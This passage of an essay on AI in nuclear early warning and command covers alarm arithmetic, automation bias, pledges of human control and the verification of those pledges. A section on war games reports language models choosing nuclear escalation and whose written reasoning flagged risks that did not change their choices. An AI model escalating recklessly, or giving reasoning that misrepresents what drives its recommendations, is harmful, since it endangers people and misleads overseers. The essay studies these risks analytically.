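The case shows that a person can reject a false alarm by using knowledge that the machine lacks, but not how often people do so. Petrov became famous because he was right, and another officer with the same data might have passed the warning on. Even then, war might not have followed, because Petrov could not launch anything and his superiors might have found the same reasons for doubt. But Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB counter-intelligence chief, said that the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, deeply distrusted the Americans, and that a confirmed warning could have led the leadership to think of attacking first.

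### What an alarm means

To interpret an alarm, a commander has to know how reliable the system is and how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Suppose a system detects 99 percent of attacks, and on any day without an attack it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, which works out at one every 27 years. If *p* is the chance of an attack that day, the chance that an alarm is real is

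0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.0001 × (1 − *p*)).

| Chance of an attack that day, before the alarm | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% |

The satellites and software are the same in the first and last rows. In the first row, a million days would include about one attack and 100 false alarms, so nearly every alarm would be false. In the last row, 10,000 days would include about 100 attacks and one false alarm.

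Petrov's argument about the number of missiles can be included in the same calculation. Suppose that only 1 real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, while false alarms always show that few. Even in a crisis that had raised the daily chance of attack to 1 in 100, the alarm would be only 50 percent likely to be real, instead of 99 percent.

Suppose that software does this calculation and shows the commander only the result, a score of 50 percent. The commander thinks the crisis has made an attack 100 times more likely than in normal times, and so raises the score to 99 percent. But if the software had already allowed for the crisis, 50 percent was correct and the commander has counted the crisis twice. The correction is simple arithmetic for anyone who knows the software's starting assumption, but a commander who doesn't know it cannot tell whether the score needs correcting,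 or in which direction.

The engineers may not have chosen the starting assumption deliberately. A learned model tends to pick it up from the proportion of attacks in its training data. If half of the training examples are attacks, and nobody corrects for this, the model will score events as though an attack happened every other day. An alarm with a 1 percent chance of being a real attack in peacetime would then show on the screen as 99.99 percent.

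### The case for better warning

The same arithmetic supports using AI in warning systems. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams argued in *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021) that AI could strengthen nuclear stability, partly by improving warning and giving leaders more time to decide. If software cut the daily chance of a false alarm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, the chance that a peacetime alarm was real would rise from 1 percent to 50 percent. Raising the detection rate from 99 to 99.9 percent would barely change that chance.

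Combining different sensors helps even more. If a satellite and a radar each have a 1 in 10,000 daily chance of a false alarm, and their faults are unrelated, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. An alarm from both would be about 99 percent likely to be real, even in peacetime. Infrared satellites and radars work on different physical principles, so their errors are less likely to coincide than those of several algorithms trained on the same simulations. The Soviet Union corrected the fault behind Petrov's alarm in a similar way, by checking the readings against a satellite in a different orbit.

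Later writers have made this case more narrowly. Hruby and Miller thought decision-support tools were probably stabilising, and Agahi pointed to software that could flag a faulty sensor. Both uses would give a person in Petrov's position something to check while leaving the decision to them.

Whether AI would give leaders extra time is less certain. A missile launched from a submarine might arrive in 15 minutes. If software cut assessment from five minutes to one, a leader would gain four minutes, in which radar might confirm the attack or fail to. That would be valuable, since Petrov learned more with each minute he waited. But with faster assessment, a government that had been unable to launch before incoming missiles landed might now be able to, and might adopt a policy of doing so. Its leaders would then face a deadline they did not have before.

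### Why a learned model is hard to question

In a rule-based warning system, an engineer can trace an alarm to the rule that produced it, such as one triggered when a heat source exceeds a certain brightness for a certain number of seconds. A neural network has no such rule to find, because its output depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, point out that developers can specify and test the learning algorithm, but cannot scrutinise what a model has learned as closely as they could a set of rules.

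Explanation methods can partly show why a system gave its advice. One common kind produces a map of the parts of an image that most affected the output. For Petrov's false alarm, such a map would probably have highlighted the bright patches above the American missile fields. But it would also have highlighted them if they had been rocket exhaust, so Petrov could not have used it to tell whether the alarm was real.

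A more useful method is to change the input and see whether the output changes. If an engineer had altered the angle of the sun in the data and the alarm had disappeared, the fault would have been obvious. But someone would first have to suspect sunlight, and a duty officer with a few minutes is unlikely to test every possible cause. Other researchers fit a simpler model that imitates the complicated one near a particular case, or look for recognisable patterns inside the network. The simpler model may be wrong about the unusual case that matters, and analysing a network's internal patterns is hard to finish during an attack.

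*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports that explanations of an AI system's advice can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that work best encourage users to check the advice independently. A weather map or a second sensor might therefore help a duty officer more than a description of the model's reasoning.

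Language models can write out their reasoning before answering, which provides another kind of explanation. Their developers reported in 2026 that this written reasoning does not always show what produced the answer.

The lack of training data is an even bigger problem than the model's structure. Recorded test launches usually involve one or a few missiles from familiar sites, without jamming or decoys, so engineers have to simulate a large attack.

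A simulation reflects its designers' beliefs about how a war would start. If they believed, as Petrov did, that a first strike would be massive, a model trained on the simulation would learn to give low scores to small attacks. Petrov could state this assumption when his superiors questioned him, and they could argue with it. In a trained network, the same assumption would be spread across millions of numbers, and an officer using the network might not know anyone had made it.

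Simulators may also be easier to attack than the nuclear systems that depend on them. Avin and Amadae list them among the peripheral systems that could pose a threat, along with communications satellites and the networks that carry news to officials. Many of these also serve conventional forces, so governments may not classify them as nuclear or protect them as carefully. If an intruder altered the simulations, a model trained on them could learn the wrong lesson even if nobody had touched the command system.

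### How people respond to a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on bad advice or to do nothing because no alert appeared. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own judgement over the computer's, as Petrov had.

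Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people use such advice in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024). They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Each person completed five practice rounds and ten real ones. In most of the real rounds, respondents answered, received a suggestion and could then change their answer. The suggestion came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the suggestion was right.

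In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little experience tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most experienced. Horowitz and Kahn compared the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. If the pattern holds for officials, a minister who has used AI for routine office work may be more likely to trust an AI warning system too much than one who has never used AI.

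In the newer study, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong and respondents could see enough of the aircraft to check it, the estimated chance of following the advice was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the comparison group. These estimates adjust for age, sex, AI background and performance in practice.

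This is encouraging, but the comparison is not entirely fair to the public. In the practice rounds, the public group was right 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance, while the cadets were right 77 percent of the time, so the public had more reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment should remove some of this difference, though five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The researchers also surveyed the two groups three years apart, and they do not claim to have proved that military training caused the cadets' better results.

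The study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials and classifies this as algorithm aversion. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because the analysis appears to include rounds in which the advice matched the respondent's first answer and there was nothing to change. Under the experiment's design, 702 people would have received AI advice in about 1,560 of the easier rounds, which is close to the 1,592 analyzed.

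The cadets hardly distinguished between human and AI advice, but they changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as sensible trust. In the experiment, however, advice from a "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. A real test record should be more informative, but an officer who relies on it is still trusting whoever ran the tests and described the results.

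Judging a nuclear warning would be harder than identifying aircraft. In the easier rounds, respondents could compare the image with a guide, but a commander who receives a missile alert cannot look at the missile. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A warning system that gives one false alarm every 27 years would be extremely consistent. Most officers would retire without seeing one, so they could learn to doubt the system only through training exercises.

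### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Unlike warning software, language models could affect nuclear decisions by summarising a crisis or recommending a response. Researchers have mostly studied this by having models play national leaders. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because they tested older models and gave them little chance to learn from an opponent over many turns.

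*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played each of the others six times and a copy of themselves once, making 21 games and 329 turns. They acted as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Nine games had no deadline in the scenario and could last up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

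Both sides wrote out their assessments and predictions, then moved at the same time. They picked their actions from 30 verbal descriptions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the numerical scale Payne used to rank them. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming more severe, and only the side that took it would know this was an accident.

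The rules favoured escalation. The side that chose the more severe action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead won the game. Some scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, both players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that failing to act first meant "certain destruction". A high rate of nuclear use is therefore less surprising than it would be in a game that rewarded compromise.

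| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached the "limited nuclear use" level or higher | Games in which its action became all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 1, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 2, by accident |

The win counts exclude games that models played against themselves. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn of the first-strike scenario. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but twice chose an action severe enough for an accident to raise it to the top of the escalation scale. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was returning forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only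 a quarter of the time.

Press accounts of the study differ on how often the models used nuclear weapons. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported at least one tactical detonation in 20 of the 21 games. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* put tactical use at about 75 percent. King's College London, where Payne works, announced that the models chose nuclear signalling in 95 percent of the simulated crises. Such signalling could be no more than an alert or a threat.

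Payne's paper gives the figure of 95 percent twice. One is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals. The other is the share with "tactical nuclear use", a category that includes every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike. Two of the higher-ranked actions, threats against cities and a final warning, do not involve firing a weapon, so a game could count as nuclear use because one side made an extreme threat. The paper supports the claim that at least one side reached this level in 95 percent of games, but the share in which somebody actually used a weapon may be lower. Live Science's figure is close to 76 percent, the average of the three models' separate rates, which may explain it.

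GPT-5.2's change of behaviour under a deadline matters more to a commander than the overall rate. It reached the level of limited nuclear use in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. An official who had tested it only in open-ended crises would have considered it cautious, perhaps too cautious. An incoming missile imposes a deadline, so the advice could change just when the official had least time to question it. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so time pressure may not be the whole explanation. Whatever the cause, the model's record in one kind of crisis would be a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

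The written reasoning gave some warning, but not a reliable one. In one game, Claude's output included a warning that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", but on the same turn Claude chose to threaten cities. Gemini's output included the possibility that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal preparations for a real strike, but still predicted restraint. A commander who read either text might have been reassured to see the danger mentioned, even though mentioning it had not changed the recommendation.

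Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model sent its opponent a message explaining that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts presented this as an option to consider. If officials relied on a model to draft messages in a real crisis, the idea of explaining an accident would have to come from them.

These games do not show how an advisory system would behave in service. The models played leaders who could act on their own choices, whereas an adviser answers to people who can ask for other options, reject them all or consult somebody else. The prompts also assigned personalities, including an unpredictable, dramatic leader willing to take high risks, so some of the recklessness came from the role. A government would probably adapt a model with its own data, instructions and restrictions, any of which could make it more cautious or more aggressive. Payne also notes that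 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions about all his findings, and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested. His results are a reason to test advisory systems under time pressure, but they do not estimate the risk that a particular system would recommend a nuclear strike.

### What secrecy does to testing

A commander can make up for some of this opacity by knowing a system's record. Petrov, an engineer, could doubt the satellite software without understanding it in detail because he knew that the system was new and that people had questioned its reliability. Compartmentation, which limits secret information to those who need it for their work, could deprive a commander of such knowledge. The designers might know the weaknesses of the training data, and the sensor engineers which readings are unreliable, while the officer on duty sees only a score.

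Secrecy also makes it easier to hide embarrassing faults. Petrov received no reward because, he said, the incident and other bugs embarrassed his superiors and the influential scientists behind the system. The public did not learn of the false alarm until 1998, so for 15 years outside engineers had no chance to ask what else could fool the satellites.

A small programme also has trouble running enough tests. If testers run *n* realistic, independent trials without a failure, they can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show with that confidence that a system raises false alarms on fewer than 1 in 10,000 days, they would need about 30,000 days without one, or 82 years. Testers could simulate those days more quickly, but they would find only the problems that somebody thought to simulate, and a secret programme has few outsiders to suggest others.

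Suppose a compartmented team has been able to run only 300 realistic trials, all successful. The team can rule out a daily false-alarm rate above 1 in 100, but cannot set the limit much lower. In a crisis with a 1 in 100 daily chance of attack, an alarm would be 99 percent likely to be real if the system performed as its designers hope, but only 50 percent likely if its false-alarm rate were 1 in 100. A leader outside the compartment might see the 99 percent figure on the screen and hear only that the system had passed every test.

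## What states promise about human control and what can be checked

A government can promise that no machine will launch its nuclear weapons even if it does not fully understand its warning software. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear powers: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All five have now made some version of this promise. None is legally binding, and they cover different parts of the command chain.

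### The promises in order

In July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), to a conference reviewing the NPT. They promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" should include detecting and assessing an attack, and "executing" should include transmitting the order and launching. But the three governments did not mention AI or say which actions are critical, so it is unclear whether the promise covers a program that discards some satellite readings before an analyst sees them. They also promised procedures that would give leaders "sufficient time" in a crisis, without saying how long that is.

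President Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower statement in Lima in November 2024. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House as saying that they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and reports that the official Chinese summary echoed this. The statement covers the decision but not the warnings and assessments that lead to it. It also doesn't define "control", so a president who used the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed could claim to have controlled the decision by choosing the response months earlier.

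The UN General Assembly went further on 1 December 2025 in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, whether or not they contain AI. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies confirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The word "initiate" is ambiguous, because a warning program that alerts a president with ten minutes left to respond has arguably initiated a decision, even though a human makes it. The Assembly also asked states to tell "relevant forums" how they carry out these policies, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", so each government can decide what to withhold.

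Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, write that the resolution is not legally binding and that states still have to work out what human control and oversight mean. They count only learned models as AI in nuclear command. If governments adopt that definition, the policies the Assembly asked for would not have to mention a rule-based system like Perimeter, though the Assembly's general demand for human control would still apply to it.

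The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear state voted for it. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. France, the United Kingdom and the United States said the text left out the potential benefits of AI in nuclear command, and China gave a similar reason. Pakistan objected that the resolution did not account for differences in how nuclear states manage their command systems and how much they disclose about them.

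These votes are poor evidence that any of the nine wants to automate launches, since three of the opponents had already promised human control. The United States' objections seem to have been partly about the UN. It also voted against a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States complained the text could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology.

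Washington has preferred to deal with Beijing directly. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls AI incidents "SI incidents" because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry also announced the channel and said the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The announcements do not define an incident or specify whether the channel covers nuclear command. War on the Rocks points out that the arrangement has no means of verification or enforcement and does not limit what either country builds.

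Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Afterwards the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported. That wording covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it requires less than human control, because an officer who forwards a machine's order is also involved.

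The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua said that Xi told Trump their countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is a shared aim that does not specify who must approve a military operation. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It also reports that they still have to decide which actions are "major" and how much human participation is enough.

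### Russia's position

Russia voted against resolution 80/23, arguing that nuclear states should discuss the subject among themselves before the General Assembly did. A few months later it made its own promise in a national report for the 2026 NPT review conference. The newsletter article *Messages from Moscow* gives an English version, in which Russia "ensures decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict control by the country's highest political and military leaders. The newsletter's author had not seen Russia make such a statement before.

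Only Russia's promise mentions "judgment". That makes it the most demanding in this respect, because someone can approve a launch without exercising any judgment. But Russia has not said how it ensures judgment, or how the promise applies to Perimeter.

Russia is less willing to negotiate limits. Kommersant's *МИД*, a Russian newspaper report on the same document, says Moscow believes international agreements on AI will be needed but considers it too early to discuss them. Moscow first wants to analyse how existing law applies to weapons that use AI.

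Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen to issue a "peace declaration" that promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration also covered UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials, but added nothing on AI in nuclear command.

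The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said there was no reason to expect the nuclear talks soon. He also wanted any security agreement to cover everything that affects strategic stability, including new military technologies, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026). AI could therefore be on the agenda if talks begin, but an agreement on human control might have to wait until the three countries settle many harder questions.

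### Why the promise is hard to check

Nuclear arms control has mostly worked by counting physical objects. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers each, and the two governments exchanged data and inspected each other's bases. Missile silos and submarines take years to build and are large enough for satellites to photograph.

Human control can't be verified by counting objects. A satellite can photograph a command post but can't show whether the software inside waits for a person's approval. The same computers might run an automated launch program, a logistics planner or both, so finding AI hardware would prove little. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) starts from the fact that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. States that want to limit the military uses don't want to lose the civilian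 ones. A ban on powerful computers in command posts would have a similar drawback, because it would also prevent their use for logistics planning.

A government could also let foreign engineers confirm that its launch program requires human approval, then install a different version the next day. A digital fingerprint of the approved program is a partial remedy. It is a short string of characters, computed from the code, that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the code. Inspectors could later compare it with a fingerprint taken from the program on the machine, and a foreign government could hold the fingerprint without being able to reconstruct the code. But inspectors would need regular access to the machine and would have to trust the device that reads it. The check also would not detect a second computer in another room running different software.

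Even complete access to the equipment would not show whether the humans use their authority. Suppose an exercise log records that an officer approved all 200 of the system's recommendations. A careful officer working with an excellent system would produce this record, and so would one who approved everything without looking. Examiners could tell them apart by adding ten plainly wrong recommendations. The careful officer might reject nine of these and the careless one none. Given the evidence on automation bias, this would be a useful test for a government to run on its own staff. A foreign government could rely less on the result, because the host could have warned the officer or chosen an unusually careful one.

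In the American case, a person could formally approve a nuclear decision while exercising little judgment over it, without anybody breaking a promise. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director Daryl Kimball, quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission and help it interpret "vast data streams". Kimball warns that the speed of such tools may weaken human oversight of both nuclear plans and the final decision. For example, a president might choose among three options without knowing that software had discarded a fourth. The 2022 promise to maintain human control over "informing" decisions should prevent this, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

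### When inspectors learn too much

Governments could solve some of these problems by letting inspectors see more. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why they often refuse. In the paper's model, one state might secretly build weapons and another might monitor it. For an agreement to work, monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating to deter it, but must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more openness than this limit allows, no agreement can work, even when both states would prefer one to an arms race.

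In this model, inspections can reveal other secrets kept in the same place as the thing being checked, and this can prevent agreement. Mistrust alone does not, because if inspections revealed nothing of military value, some level of inspection would always be good enough, however tempting it was to cheat.

Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's main examples. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. The obstruction looked like evidence of hidden weapons and contributed to the 2003 war.

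Nuclear command systems may be even harder to check. They exist partly to keep leaders alive and in contact with their forces, so an inspector who visited a command post would learn something about how to kill the leaders or cut them off. Even a government with no automated launcher would have good reason to refuse the visit, so a rival should be cautious about treating a refusal as evidence of one.

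The two requirements can conflict. Suppose a state has 20 secret command posts and promises that none contains an automatic launcher. If one does, inspectors who visit *m* posts chosen at random have an *m*/20 chance of finding it. The rival will accept the agreement only if inspections would catch such a violation at least half the time, which takes 10 visits. The state thinks it could safely reveal no more than four posts, so no number of visits satisfies both governments.

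Software makes the conflict worse because a state can cheat quickly. Coe and Vaynman show that a state needs closer monitoring when its rival could rapidly gain a new capability that would matter a great deal. A warship takes years to build, so occasional monitoring is enough, and spies could verify the naval limits of the 1920s and 1930s without inspections. An officer could switch a retaliation system to automatic in minutes. To catch that during a crisis, inspectors would have to be at the post all the time, including when the host would most want them gone.

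Their argument also suggests where inspection might be possible. In the Cold War, the superpowers agreed to inspections in the rare cases where they thought inspectors would learn little beyond what they came to check. Rivals already know where each other's missile silos are, so inspecting the controls at a silo's launch centre might expose fewer new secrets than inspecting a hidden command post. This would not help with submarines or mobile launchers, whose positions are secret.

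### What governments could show each other

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle that humans authorize any launch into operational safeguards. Analysts and governments have suggested several steps, most of which would reveal much less than a full inspection.

| Proposal | What a rival would learn | What could stay secret |
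|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | That official policy rules out automated launch | How the command system works |
| Description of where humans decide | Which steps need a person's approval | Names, places, timing and software |
| Physical separation | That AI networks have no connection to launch controls | The AI and its data |
| Two-person mechanical controls | That two people must act to launch | Codes and communication routes |
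| Incident notification | That something went wrong by accident | The cause |
| Shared test standards | Which failures each side tests for | The models and detailed results |

Publishing a doctrine is the easiest step, but a rival can check almost none of what it promises. It may have more effect at home than abroad, since an officer ordered to build something forbidden can point to the published policy. Legislation adds a little more assurance, because a government would normally have to change the law publicly.

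A government could at least make its promise of human control specific by saying which of the five steps from detection to execution need a person's approval. It might declare, for example, that an analyst must confirm every missile warning with a second type of sensor before it reaches the president. That would settle whether an automatic filter on satellite readings breaks the promise. It would also give former officials and legislators something precise to compare with what they know. But a detailed description could identify people whose death or absence would delay a launch, so a government would probably describe jobs and leave out places and numbers.

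Physical separation would keep launch controls off any network that runs AI. Pravda.Ru, a Russian news site relaying the South China Morning Post, describes a version in which intelligence reaches command centres only through "data diodes", devices that let data pass in one direction, with a human operator in between. Cables and devices are much easier to inspect than a learned model. A diode pointing towards the command centre stops data from flowing back, but it lets a false warning through like any other message. The operator would still have to catch bad advice, and the arrangement would prevent an automatic launch only if the AI had no other connection to the missiles.

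The same article mentions mechanical locks that need two keys. Two people turning keys would be a clear physical sign of human control, and inspectors might be able to watch a demonstration without learning any codes. But the demonstration would prove human control only if the missile could not be launched without the keys. If Timoshenko is right that Soviet missiles would have responded to Perimeter's command rockets "in automatic mode", an inspector could have watched two officers turn their keys and wrongly concluded that a launch required them. Inspectors would also have to examine the missile's radio receiver, which its owner would want to hide.

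Incident notification has the longest record. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States used it to prevent misunderstandings during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. The two governments agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987, and the United States and Russia extended the centers' work to cyber incidents in 2013. War on the Rocks presents these as precedents for the US-China channel. A government could use such a channel to say that a drone had strayed because of a software fault, without explaining the fault. It could also falsely call a deliberate probe an accident. That excuse would become less believable with repetition, but a single lie might be enough to mislead the other side at the start of an attack.

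The precedents also show how easily a government can withdraw. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. But when a government suddenly stops reporting, the other side may still infer that something has changed.

Shared test standards would commit both sides to testing their warning software against certain causes of failure, such as the reflected sunlight that set off the Soviet false alarm in 1983. Neither side would have to hand over its software. However, a detailed list of test cases would reveal what each side expects an attack to look like, and engineers could tune a system to pass known tests. Each side would also have to trust the other's reported results. But unlike most of the other proposals, this one would be worth following even if the other side cheated, because a country is safer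 when its own warning system gives fewer false alarms.

In 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the idea of costly signals to AI. A costly signal is a step that an insincere government would find hard to take, so taking it is some evidence of sincerity. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a state keeps humans in control. Every state that does would publish a doctrine saying so, but nine in ten of those that don't might publish one too. Publication would then raise the rival's confidence only from 70 to 72 percent. If every honest state but only three in ten dishonest ones would let inspectors examine their launch controls, agreeing to inspection would raise it from 70 to 89 percent.

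Coe and Vaynman's argument implies that this signal is weaker, because some honest states would also refuse inspection. If half of honest states refused, agreeing to an inspection would raise the rival's confidence to about 80 percent, while refusing would lower it only to about 63 percent. The signal would also lose most of its value if a dishonest state could easily build a hidden route around the controls it displayed, which is usually easy to do with software.

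Political reluctance may matter as much as these technical limits. In September 2026, Trump said of sharing AI with China that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". He objected to sharing the technology itself, which a notification channel does not require. Shared test standards and inspections of command equipment would come closer to what he ruled out.

### Whether disclosure helps an attacker

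Military planners can object that anything a state reveals about its command system will help someone attack it. Green and Long's trade-off between revealing and concealing partly supports this objection, and governments are right to hide a learned model or a bunker's location. The usual reply is that a state can disclose that humans control its weapons without disclosing how they do so.

An attacker would learn little just from knowing that people are part of a country's nuclear command system. The five recognised nuclear powers have already announced this, and an attacker planning to disable another country's system would assume it anyway. The attacker might try to deceive those people, but it could do so without official confirmation that they exist.

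Details of timing would be more useful to an attacker. If a government promised never to launch until radar had confirmed a satellite warning, an attacker could estimate how many minutes it had to destroy the missiles on the ground, or might attack the radar first. A state with plenty of submarines could accept this risk because it does not need to launch quickly. A state that relies on vulnerable land-based missiles might reasonably keep the rule secret.

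Another weakness of the reply is that the less a government says about the mechanism, the less its rival can check. A statement that humans are in control is safe to publish mainly because it contains so little detail. To be more reassuring, a government would have to find details that its rival can check but that would not help an attacker.

Some physical safeguards would stay nearly as secure if states disclosed how they work. Cryptographers design codes to stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about the method except the key. A two-key lock can work the same way, because an enemy who knows how it is built still needs the keys and people to turn them. Announcing that launch controls have no connection to an AI network might also discourage hackers from trying to reach them through it. A learned model is easier to fool once an enemy has a copy, so states could disclose more about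 their locks and cables than about their software. Rivals would still have to guess about warning and assessment, the steps where AI is most likely to be in use.

### Deterring an attack on the leadership

A believable promise of human control might also lead a rival to hope it could prevent retaliation by killing the people who could order it. Perimeter was meant to remove that hope by making retaliation possible even if the leadership was killed.

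How much a promise weakens deterrence depends on which humans it refers to. In the earlier example, the attacker put the chance of retaliation without automation at 5 percent, and anything above 9.1 percent would have deterred it. Now suppose the defender has three backup commanders in different places, and the attacker thinks each has a 20 percent chance of surviving and choosing to retaliate. If those chances are independent, the overall chance of retaliation is

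1 − 0.95 × 0.8³ ≈ 51 percent.

This is far above the threshold, although no machine can launch anything. Britain's submarine commanders and the American airborne command post provided this kind of insurance.

Retaliation is less certain with human backups than with a machine that is always on. In the example, an attacker that feared it was about to be attacked would be deterred only if the chance of retaliation were above about 55 percent. Three backup commanders would leave the chance just below that, and a fourth would raise it to 61 percent. An automated system that the attacker knew about would raise it to 90 percent, but the attacker would also have to believe that the system was switched on.

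A government that wants to deter an attack on its leaders should therefore word its promise carefully. "No launch without a human decision" still allows backup commanders to order a launch, but if the promise were "no launch without a decision by the president", a rival that believed it would see that killing the president could prevent retaliation.

Russia's national report says that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, but in most accounts of Perimeter, officers in a bunker take the last step after the leadership is dead. Russia could argue that whoever switched the system on had already made the decision. If that argument also covered a system with no officers, the promise of human control would rule out very little.

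Backup commanders are a risk too, because each could misread a situation and start a war, as McNamara feared. Requiring two people at each post to agree would reduce that danger, but it would also make retaliation less likely. If each of two officers independently had a 20 percent chance of surviving and being willing to launch, the chance that both would survive and be willing is 4 percent. In practice it would be higher, because officers in the same bunker would tend to survive or die together.
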